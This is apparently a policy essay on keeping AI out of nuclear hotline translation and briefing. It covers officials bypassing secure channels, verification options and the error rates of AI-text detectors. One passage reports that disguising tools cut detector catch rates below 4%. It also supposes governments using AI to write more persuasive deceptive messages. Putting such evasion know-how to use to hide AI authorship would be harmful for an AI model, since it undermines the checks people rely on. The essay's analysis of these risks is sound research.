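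Other defence staff have had better reasons for using unauthorised tools. A companion review, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), examined seven earlier investigations. Some employees used unauthorised video apps and personal laptops at the start of the pandemic because their offices were unprepared for remote work. Others used outside apps because they looked secure.

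None of this involved a foreign leader, but leaders have similar habits with each other. The former diplomat Slunkin (2025) writes in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* that they now text on social networks or call without the usual protocol. Nobody seems to count these contacts, so their growth is only an impression, but examples are easy to find. In January 2026, Trump published a text message in which Emmanuel Macron, the president of nuclear-armed France, said he did not understand what Trump was doing on Greenland.

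Macron wrote in English, but if Xi or Putin texted the president in their own language, the phone might translate the message with a tap, introducing an AI intermediary that no official had chosen. A phone call leaves no original to check unless someone records it, and a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking.

### When the links fail

Sometimes officials have no working channel to go round. On 18 February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Geneva in which diplomats, policy experts and technologists played through a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries. The crisis began with damage to undersea cables that cut the internet and secure military communications, and more failures followed on later turns.

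The players explored using social media posts and public addresses to reach the other side, but these created their own credibility problems and fed distrust. That makes sense because a leader who posts "we do not want war" is also talking to voters, allies and the armed forces, and the adversary has to guess which audience the message is meant for. Go-betweens and official diplomats could vouch for a message, but using them could cause serious delays.

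The institute describes these findings as preliminary, and it has an interest in the result because it promotes CATALINK as a fallback for this situation. The Geneva exercise shows what people try when the secure line is dead. Better equipment would help with that problem but not with Hegseth's, since he already had it.

### Envoys and the other side's interpreters

Steve Witkoff, a property developer whom Trump made his envoy to Putin, doesn't speak Russian. In several meetings with Putin in 2025 he used Kremlin interpreters instead of bringing his own, according to an NBC News investigation described in Fenbert's *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports* (2025). Crooks and Liars' *Witkoff Uses Kremlin Translators In Meetings With Putin* (2025) reprints an NBC passage that lists meetings on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April.

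This is the opposite of receiving-end translation. Putin's staff chose both the English that Witkoff heard and the Russian that Putin heard in reply, and Witkoff could not follow what Putin and the interpreter said to each other. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told NBC that he had listened to Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meeting and "the language is never the same". The White House replied that Witkoff followed all security protocols in coordination with the State Department, which doesn't answer McFaul's point about language.

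No public source traces a particular mistake to those interpreters. A serious misunderstanding followed a later meeting, on 6 August 2025, though the published accounts don't say who interpreted. Witkoff told Trump that Putin was ready to make large territorial concessions, and Trump hailed "great progress" and agreed to a summit, according to The Japan Times (2025). According to a Reuters account summarised in The Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff misunderstood Putin's Ukraine land swap offer, left European leaders 'startled'* (2025), Witkoff reported that Putin had offered to withdraw from the Ukrainian regions of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. Two days after the meeting, he told European officials that Putin had made no such offer. Witkoff had no State Department notetaker at the meeting, so he had no American record to check.

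In *Did the White House Not Understand What Putin Was Really Offering?*, Salama and Lemire give a different account. Their sources said that Putin had offered to give up Russia's legal claim to the two regions, and that Witkoff never asked whether Russian soldiers would leave. If so, the interpreter may have translated every word correctly. A Russian text of the offer would have shown which version was right, or at least that the offer did not mention soldiers leaving. The two lost days were an embarrassment in peace talks, but a nuclear crisis could easily be over in less time.

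An envoy can also leave a government with two channels, and a rival that hears different things from the minister and the envoy can believe whichever it prefers. In October 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to his Russian counterpart and realised that Moscow's demands hadn't changed, and a planned summit in Budapest fell through. Fortune (2025) reported that Witkoff was meanwhile putting together what became a 28-point peace plan, and that European governments that trusted Rubio's contacts didn't know about it.

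The White House has since fixed part of this. When Witkoff met Putin in September 2026, officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Treasury joined him, according to Axios' *Witkoff and Kushner meet with Putin about ending Ukraine war* (2026). With more Americans in the room, more people can take notes, but in the statement Axios quoted, the White House didn't say who interpreted.

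### Pasting the text into a chatbot

Unapproved AI use is common in government offices. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports that about 27% of government professionals admit to using AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals in all sectors. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools.

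People use unapproved AI more when their employer gives them nothing better. Public First's Google-funded *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Where approved tools and support were scarce, 64% of enthusiastic AI users logged in with personal accounts, and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing.

Senior officials also put sensitive material into public AI tools, even when their jobs should make them aware of the risk. In the summer of 2025 the acting head of the American civilian cyber-defence agency uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, according to a Politico report that Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, quoted in a letter to him.

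These surveys covered ordinary offices, not the few people who handle secret messages between presidents. A translator on the Moscow link works behind locked doors, and pasting the Russian into a chatbot there would take real effort. The risk is greater later, when the English translation has reached the White House and an adviser with four minutes before a meeting wants to know what it means. Most advisers who turned to a chatbot would probably just be trying to save time, but they would be giving the message to an outside company and getting back a summary that nobody had checked.

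### Reading only the brief

There is no public evidence that a leader has acted on an AI-written brief without reading the original message, but there is good evidence that officials now produce such briefs. Slunkin writes that diplomats use AI to translate, summarise documents, prepare briefing books and study the personalities of the people they will meet. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, New York State's chief AI officer, described similar habits in a Carnegie Council panel discussion, *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026). Her examples included diplomats who use AI to edit a text because the talks are not in their native language.

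Vaswani (2026) says in *AI can analyze a crisis. It can't broker peace* that the State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarise information. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a personal "second brain", a searchable AI collection of speeches, transcripts and other material. Such a tool could produce the briefs that junior staff traditionally wrote. If a minister gets a brief this way, there is no adviser in between who might have read the original.

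No foreign ministry appears to publish the share of its staff who use AI for translation or briefing, so the closest figures cover public employees in general.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| US public-sector employees using AI at least a few times a year, late 2025 | 43%, up from 17% in mid-2023 |
| US public-sector employees using it daily or several times a week, late 2025 | 21%, up from 10% in 2023 |
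| Public servants in ten countries who use AI, early 2026 | 74% |
| US federal agencies using AI, January 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The first two rows are Gallup's figures, as reported by Smart Cities Dive. Gallup suggests that use has grown partly because the tools are cheap and need little training, so employees can experiment on their own. The third row comes from Public First. The last comes from Kelly (2026), *New Google Public Sector research shows that nearly 90% of federal agencies*, which draws on a Google-commissioned survey of 250 technology managers and advisers in civilian and defence agencies. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites a separate EY survey that put daily use among public employees at 51%, more than twice Gallup's figure for daily and near-daily use combined, so the totals evidently depend a lot on whom the pollsters ask.

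The best figure for defence ministries measures how many people have access to AI tools, not how many use them. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to roughly three million military and civilian staff and contractors. The service is for unclassified work, so a leader's crisis message shouldn't go into it.

These figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. Britain's Foreign Office, for instance, has a tool that drafts replies to emails about lost passports for officers to approve, which is much less serious than telling a prime minister what Putin wants. But people who let AI summarise every other document will expect it to summarise a leader's crisis message too.

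### Slow procedures that people do keep

Officials who bypass secure systems get more attention than those who use them, because inspectors don't write reports about compliance. The commander of the Yemen operation sent an email about the strikes over the classified network the evening before the Signal chat, and three more on the day of the chat. Hegseth also used secure systems. He spoke to the command from his secure room and had a call with its commander nine minutes before he posted the strike times on Signal.

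So the same person followed one procedure and ignored another within minutes. He may have followed the first because he needed the commander to confirm that the mission was going ahead, which no group chat could have done. He used Signal to tell colleagues what he already knew. If this is right, a hotline has an advantage over most secure systems, because it carries the other leader's exact words, which a leader badly wants in a crisis.

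David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official, said at the Geneva workshop that hotlines depend on authority delegated in advance, trust and aligned incentives, and that even a resilient military line fails if one side hesitates to answer. Johnson and Kosygin had strong reasons to answer in 1967, and they kept writing despite waits of several hours. But they had fewer alternatives than leaders have now, so their patience is only moderate evidence of how leaders would behave in 2026.

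Practice also helps, but on the Moscow link the operators get most of it. They test the line every hour, so they are unlikely to forget the procedure. A president may go a whole term without seeing a message from the line, and may never have learned the procedure.

Ordinary diplomacy also catches some mistakes. Witkoff corrected his account of Putin's offer during a call that Rubio had arranged with European national security advisers. And only 27% of government professionals admit to using unapproved AI, although some of the others presumably use it too.

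This suggests that officials will use the hotline for the message itself but will be tempted to go elsewhere for help understanding it. If so, an official is more likely to have AI write a brief on the message, or to paste it into a translation tool, than a president is to ignore a letter from Xi.

### What would reduce bypass, and what it would cost

A permitted emergency route would help when the link is down. The Pentagon's instruction on messaging apps allows an exception only if three conditions are all met: an emergency or other critical need, official systems that are "unavailable, impractical, or unreliable", and a benefit to the government's mission. A hotline rule could copy this but should leave out "impractical", because anyone in a hurry can claim it. It should also name the fallback and the person who may authorise it. The Pentagon's technology office has acknowledged confusion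 about who may grant waivers from its own rule.

The fallback might be a second text device, much as the Nautilus Institute meant CATALINK to supplement existing hotlines. The second device would also need guarding, because an attacker could disable the main link to push everyone onto a weaker backup.

An approved offline checking tool would meet the need of the adviser who has four minutes. It could run on an isolated machine near the Situation Room and answer narrow questions about the original, such as whether a Chinese phrase can have a second meaning. Butler argues that banning AI outright tends to make people hide their use of it, and Public First's figures support this. However, Thomson Reuters, which published Butler's article, and Google both sell AI products. Forrester cautions that unapproved use continues even where approved tools exist.

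A government that supplied the tool would give up the main attraction of a human-only rule, which is that anyone can see whether staff are obeying it. It would also have to maintain a model that would usually be older than the one on the adviser's phone. If the tool is set up not to write summaries, as it should be, some people will still want one, and the translator could write a short note to be delivered after the full text.

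Regular use would give presidents the practice that operators already have. The two leaders could exchange a written message every month on an ordinary subject, such as a coming meeting, and their staffs would learn who has to be woken and which aide expects a summary. But a hotline message now gets attention partly because it is so rare, and monthly letters would weaken that signal. Either side could also stop writing after a dispute. If Beijing did so, as it refused a call after the balloon incident, Washington might read more into the silence than Beijing intended.

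A duty to repeat informal messages in full text would do the most to repair the damage from calls and envoys. American law already requires officials who use a private account to forward a complete copy to their official one within 20 days. That is soon enough for archives but too slow for a crisis, when the copy should go over the hotline before the president acts on what was said, or within the hour if action can't wait. The Americans set a precedent in 1967 when they repeated a telegram from Dean Rusk over the hotline.

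The duty can work even if only one side accepts it. After Witkoff's August meeting, Washington could have written to Moscow, "We understand that Russia offers to withdraw its troops from Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. Is that correct?" Even if Moscow had evaded the question, Washington would have learned something from the evasion.

A strict duty to repeat everything gives up deniability, which is sometimes worth having. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the Kennedys refused to put the promise in writing. Such a duty might have wrecked that bargain. It could instead cover only statements about an attack, an alert or the movement of forces, and exclude exploratory offers. Someone would then have to decide, possibly in the middle of the night, which category a remark belongs to.

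Envoys should bring their own interpreter and a notetaker, at the cost of some intimacy and two more people who might leak.

The simplest remedy for a president who reads only the brief is to have the translator read the whole message aloud before anyone comments on it. At normal speaking speed, a 250-word letter takes about two minutes. A busy president may resent being read to. The translator's voice may also add emphasis that the sender didn't intend, so the president should have the written text as well.

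Training is the remedy governments turn to most readily, but it looks weak by itself. Pentagon leaders issued several reminders about information security between 2016 and 2023, but staff kept using outside apps. As of September 2025, the department had not completed 22 of the 48 recommendations in the inspectors' seven earlier reports. The inspectors now want special training, with a test at the end, for political appointees, generals and senior civilians. That would at least reach the people most able to ignore a duty officer, except the president, who can waive an internal order at any time.

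## What another state could verify

A government may struggle to find out whether its own staff are following a translation rule, and the other government knows much less. It sees the messages it receives and how long they took to arrive, but not who wrote them or who read the messages it sent. How much that matters depends on whether the rule covers incoming or outgoing messages.

### Why incoming and outgoing messages differ

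The White House gets most of the benefit when it has a person translate a message from Moscow. A president with an accurate translation is less likely to blunder, whether or not the Kremlin takes the same care. Washington could therefore adopt this part of the rule alone, without verifying that Moscow follows it. Arms limits are different because a country that scraps its missiles while a rival secretly keeps some is worse off than before.

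Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, similarly expects agreements between states to limit AI in nuclear settings to fail because nobody could check compliance, but he thinks each state can manage the risks of its own AI through self-restraint. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), signed by former ministers, generals and diplomats, covers nuclear safeguards in general and describes stronger national safeguards as effective measures "not requiring any negotiation, treaty, or verification". The signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief.

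A rule about outgoing messages benefits the recipient more than the sender, because the recipient has to act on the words but cannot see how they were written. The sender may also have a reason to cheat. AI has out-argued debate champions in experiments, and a government that wanted to buy time before an attack might use it to make its messages more persuasive.

The division isn't clean, because a state also has a stake in how its rival reads its messages. In the Taiwan example, an American mistranslation led to a nuclear strike on Chinese missile brigades, so China had good reason to care how the White House read Chinese. The incoming part is easy to adopt alone because Washington gains nothing by misreading Xi. But Washington might still spend too little on reading him well, since an American budget officer who cuts the night translator is unlikely to consider the Chinese who might die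 as a result.

China's wording would also depend on who it expected to read the message. A veiled warning like Kosygin's in 1967 works only if the reader notices it. If Beijing expected a machine summary, it might state the threat bluntly in the first line, which would alarm a human reader. Beijing would therefore like to know that people translate its letters. Washington could safely tell it this, but naming the AI model that checks the translation would help an attacker write sentences that the model gets wrong.

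Senders also have some reason to draft carefully, because an overstated message could start an unwanted quarrel. The recipient would most want proof when the sender means to deceive, but that is when the sender is least likely to provide it.

A few duties, such as numbering messages, need no special check because the recipient can see the result. The checks below cover duties whose results the recipient can't see.

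### Checks on people and equipment

The easiest check is for each government to declare every year that people draft and translate its leader's messages, and perhaps how often it used the emergency exception. A general statement would give spies almost nothing, but detailed figures could show them which nights have no translator on duty. A government could lie, or could make a false declaration in good faith because an aide hid their use of a chatbot. Some governments are also more likely to be exposed than others. The Pentagon's own inspectors published their findings about Hegseth's Signal messages, but no comparable body is likely to publish a report on the staff around Xi or Putin. If American spies learned that Beijing was breaking its word, Washington might keep quiet to protect the source.

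The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which came out of talks among experts from five nuclear-armed states, says that declarations "are not enough". It suggests that governments voluntarily audit the AI in their nuclear command systems. An audit would make a declaration more likely to be true, but the other state would still have to trust the auditor.

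Matching terminals are the oldest idea on the list, dating to 1963, when the two sides exchanged teleprinters and so each knew what kind of machine the other was using. Two governments today could agree on one simple design, perhaps borrowing from CATALINK, that couldn't run a language model. Designing it together would reveal few secrets, but each government should build its own terminals, because one supplied by an adversary might contain a hidden transmitter. Matching terminals would show only that the terminal itself isn't drafting the messages. A clerk could still retype a chatbot's text from a laptop, and the terminal would have no record of the source.

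Inspectors could visit the room and examine the equipment. Arms control has often worked this way, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained people can repeat such a measurement and agree on the result, and that no equivalent exists for AI. Lin adds that an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and that a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose.

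Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying limits on AI in general. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that verification may be manageable if inspectors focus on things they can count, especially chips. That could work for training a frontier model, which takes a vast number of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Counting chips would not show whether a hotline uses AI, because a small model that can translate 250 words runs on an ordinary laptop.

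Inspection would also expose many secrets. A Russian inspector in the Pentagon's command center would learn about its layout, cipher equipment and staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names lack of political will and loss of privacy as the likely barriers to inspecting military production sites, and a command center is more sensitive than a factory. Even a legal right to inspect may go unused. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but none has ever been carried out.

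Observing drills would be more useful, because observers could see whether the other side has people who can do the job. For example, two Chinese officers could watch an American translator handle an invented message in a borrowed room in Geneva. An hour of fluent translation is hard to fake. The observers would also learn the translator's face, speed and weak points, and if the hosts were careless, how American officials discuss an ambiguous phrase. The drill is evidence that the hosts can follow the rule, though they could still ignore it at home. That evidence is worth having because a government with no good translators will end up using a machine whatever it has promised.

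Exchanging translators would go further. A Russian linguist posted to Washington could watch Americans translate Russian messages every day. The Russian government would already know the incoming text, having written it, but the linguist would also see the English version and hear the conversation around it, which would be secret. Each side would assume that the guest worked for an intelligence service. In a partial precedent, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado Springs around New Year 2000 and watched missile-warning data, in case a computer fault caused a false alarm. The two governments then agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but never did. A host could defeat the arrangement by sending the guest out of the room in a crisis, or by running a second, machine translation elsewhere. An annual meeting at which the two teams of translators agreed on the meaning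 of terms such as "alert level" might be more practical, although it would not verify anything.

Returning the translation lets the sender check its accuracy but not how it was made. The Americans would translate Xi's letter and send back their English version, and Chinese linguists would say whether it was right. For the collision letter, they could explain at once that *chǔzhì* meant rescue, if it did. The returned translation would also show Beijing how Washington had understood the letter, including any mistake Beijing might prefer not to correct. Beijing could also change the meaning after seeing the reaction. A good machine translation would pass as easily as a human one, and a government could return a careful human version while its president read an AI summary.

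Returning a whole letter would also add a second round of translation and checking. It would be quicker to ask only about the sentence that matters, as Washington could have done after Witkoff's August meeting. The answer wouldn't prove that anyone followed the rule, but it would address the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

### Software that claims to detect AI-written text

Retyping a message removes every trace of AI use from the equipment but leaves the wording unchanged, so a recipient might try software that looks for an AI system's style in the text. The recipient can run this software without the sender's permission or a visit to the sender, but using a commercial service would disclose a secret message to a company.

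The best systems are now very good at detecting AI-written English prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models single documents and asked who had written each one. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people.

Detection was harder when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote the prose, as when an aide gives a chatbot the president's points. On a smaller sample, the leading closed models recognised the prose as AI-written in 77 to 81% of these cases. Some of those texts had only light AI edits, so the figure for a complete AI draft would probably be higher.

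A message from Moscow arrives in Russian, however, and Desai and colleagues left all non-English text out of their false-alarm figure because they suspected that machines had translated some of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, caught about 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English. It flagged only two of 20,100 control web pages. A flag from such a detector would deserve some attention, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that a person wrote the message.

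Other detectors are much worse outside English, especially on short texts. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. One flagged 81% of them. Ozaman's own model, trained on Kazakh, flagged 8% of full-length human passages at its default setting, but 24% when given only the first 50 words. Resetting the threshold on separate human writing cut both figures to about 1%, but the model then missed a third of the short machine-written texts. Russian and Chinese detectors can be trained on far more text, but Kosygin's hotline messages averaged only 99 words, so length would still be a problem.

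India and Pakistan could write to each other in English, but AI-text detectors may misjudge English written by non-native speakers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by people whose first language was not English, all dating from before ChatGPT's release or very soon after. Depending on the detector, the share of manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from zero to 100%. A Pakistani official using one of the worst detectors could wrongly conclude that a machine had written every letter from Delhi.

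Machine use is hardest to detect in translated text. This matters if a government returns its translation for confirmation, or if a leader's staff draft in one language and send in another. A translation takes its content and order from a text that a person may have written, so it probably shows fewer signs of a machine. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers correctly labelled a literary passage as human or machine translation in 34 of 60 cases, no better than chance.

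*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on the same task, showing them a translation without its original. With no examples to learn from, the models caught only 14 to 30% of machine translations into English. On European Union legislation, the closest material in the study to a diplomatic note, all three flagged human translations as machine-made more often than they flagged actual machine translations. Newer models might detect more, but machine translations also become harder to detect as they improve.

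Classifiers trained for the task did improve when they were given passages of up to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, instead of single sentences. One caught 85% of the legislation translated into English by translation systems not included in its training data. However, its overall scores imply that it also flagged about 30% of the human translations as machine translations.

Most of the texts behind these figures were not written to fool a detector, but a government would try to fool one. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite research abstracts, then used a commercial tool to disguise the AI text. Two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the disguised abstracts. Before the disguise, the same detectors had flagged between 38 and 80% of abstracts that the model had only polished. An honest aide who tidied a paragraph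 with AI would therefore be more likely to be flagged than a ministry that disguised its use of AI. The study used an older version of Pangram, and newer versions may catch more disguised text, but the disguising tools can be updated too. A person can also disguise AI text without a tool by putting its points into their own words.

### What error rates would mean on a hotline

A detector that sounds accurate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that one message in ten breaks the rule, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 95 of the 100 that break the rule and 45 of the 900 that comply, so about a third of its 140 alarms are false. If only one message in a hundred breaks the rule, about five alarms in six are false.

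If both sides keep the rule perfectly through a crisis of 20 messages, about as many as in 1967, each message has a 95% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The same sums with measured error rates give very different answers. They again assume that one message in ten breaks the rule.

| Detector and text | Violations caught | Compliant messages flagged | Share of alarms that are false | Chance of a false alarm in 20 compliant messages |
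|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 32% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English documents | 97% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at its flag rate on recent news | 97% | 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Trained classifier, translated legislation | 85% | 30% | 76% | Over 99% |

The invented example assumes an error rate that is too high for English prose and too low for translations. The third row uses articles that Pangram classified as human-written, but a machine may have written some of them, so 0.5% could be an overestimate. No row covers a diplomatic message in Russian or Chinese, and there appears to be no public test of one.

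The 20-message figures also assume that the detector's errors are independent from one message to the next, but one leader's letters come from the same few people. If their style resembles a machine's, the detector may flag letter after letter. Formal prose seems to be at some risk of this. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of chemistry abstracts, and that scores rose with the share of long and academic words. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so some of these flags may have been correct.

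A single false alarm from an AI-text detector could do real damage. The Chinese leader's letter about the collision says that forces outside the area are not on higher alert. If an American adviser ran the letter through a detector that wrongly labeled it AI-written, the president might decide that the Chinese leader never saw the reassurance, that an intruder had taken over the line, or that Beijing was stalling. The label would support none of these conclusions, because a leader can read and approve a machine's draft as well as an aide's. But someone who already distrusted the letter could cite the detector's score as evidence. Asking Beijing about it would take perhaps half an hour and sound like an accusation.

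Trying to identify which company's AI wrote a text could make matters worse. Current models can guess, but Desai and colleagues found that the best three attributed at least 89% of texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. They think Kimi may have learned from Claude's output. An analyst who didn't know this could tell the president that an American model had written a letter from Beijing, which would make the letter look like a forgery.

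Staff should therefore keep detectors away from live messages. If a government wants to use one, it could test a batch of old messages after the crisis and compare the number of flags with the number it would expect by mistake. With a 5% error rate, it should expect about one mistaken flag in 20 messages, but seven would be worth raising at the two technical teams' next meeting. Ozaman's advice that a flag can start a conversation with a student but is never proof also applies to governments.

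### Earlier promises without full checks

Governments have often made nuclear promises that the other side could check only in part, such as those in the 1963 hotline agreement. Each government can tell from the test messages that the other is keeping the link working, but neither can see whether the other delivers messages promptly to its leader, as both promised. American officials could at least judge delivery by the replies, which fitted what Washington had written. Neither side had much to gain from cheating, because a leader who didn't receive the messages would be the first to suffer.

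Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest controlling states' conduct if banning equipment is too hard. They cite a 1972 agreement between the Americans and Soviets that set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A captain can see whether the other ship keeps its distance. For hotlines, the nearest equivalents are duties that the other state can observe, such as numbering messages and answering by a stated time.

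A promise about how crisis messages are drafted resembles the 1994 detargeting pledge. In Moscow that January, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May neither country would routinely aim its long-range nuclear missiles at the other. Neither country could check whether the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. There is no public evidence that either side broke the pledge in the years that followed, but that doesn't prove that both kept it.

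One part of the pledge was useful whatever Russia did. The Americans set their land-based missiles to aim at open ocean, so an accidental launch would be less likely to destroy a Russian city and start a war. Careful translation of incoming messages is likewise useful whatever the other state does. But Clinton told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. The government could not know this, and he left out how quickly the missiles could be re-aimed.

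Other unverified promises have failed badly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Cheating offered a military advantage, and a weapons laboratory can pass as a civilian one.

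Whether a government would benefit from cheating seems to matter more than whether another state could detect it. A government gains almost nothing by secretly misreading its adversary's letters, so a promise about incoming messages should hold about as well as the hotline agreement did. A ban on AI drafting is more fragile because a government might gain something by having AI write a more convincing lie. Human speechwriters can also lie well, so the ban would remove only part of the danger even if every government kept it.

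### Useful habit or false confidence

People who study military AI disagree about whether such promises are worth making. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called China's 2024 agreement on human control a "valuable first step" but said much work remained. A promise can change what officials do even if no other state checks it. Someone has to write the order and train the staff, and a duty officer who refuses an aide's request for an AI summary can cite the president's commitment.

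Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is fairly optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. In a November 2026 paper, it argues that how fast AI progresses matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it. It says this is slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover practices that will still be taking shape for years. The argument is weaker for translation than for large command systems, because an aide can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

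Saltini and Pan warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) that promises of human control give "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them (quoted in Su and colleagues). The 2024 affirmation has no benchmarks, rules or means of checking. Lin goes further and concludes that states shouldn't rely at all on mutual promises to give up AI in their nuclear forces. Su and colleagues also report a different objection from officials of countries without nuclear weapons, who fear that praising human control could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate.

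The two sides are partly answering different questions. Scharre and Depp ask what a promise might lead to, and Lin asks whether anyone should depend on it. A translation rule could satisfy both if neither government changed its own behaviour because of the other's promise. The White House should read a letter from Beijing the same way whether or not China has said that people write its letters. A promise not to use AI starts to do harm if an adviser cites it as proof that a harsh phrase from Beijing must be deliberate.

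A government can word its commitment so that it doesn't depend on trust. One example is "Our staff translate your messages from the original", which describes a practice that the government can keep up alone. If it instead says "Neither side will use AI to write messages", it is asking the recipient to believe something that the recipient can't check, and the recipient may feel cheated if a detector later suggests that AI was used.

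China agrees to few meetings on nuclear risks, so negotiating even a harmless ban that nobody can check leaves less time for numbering messages or agreeing on a code for a false alarm. Either of those measures would visibly work or fail the first time somebody used it.
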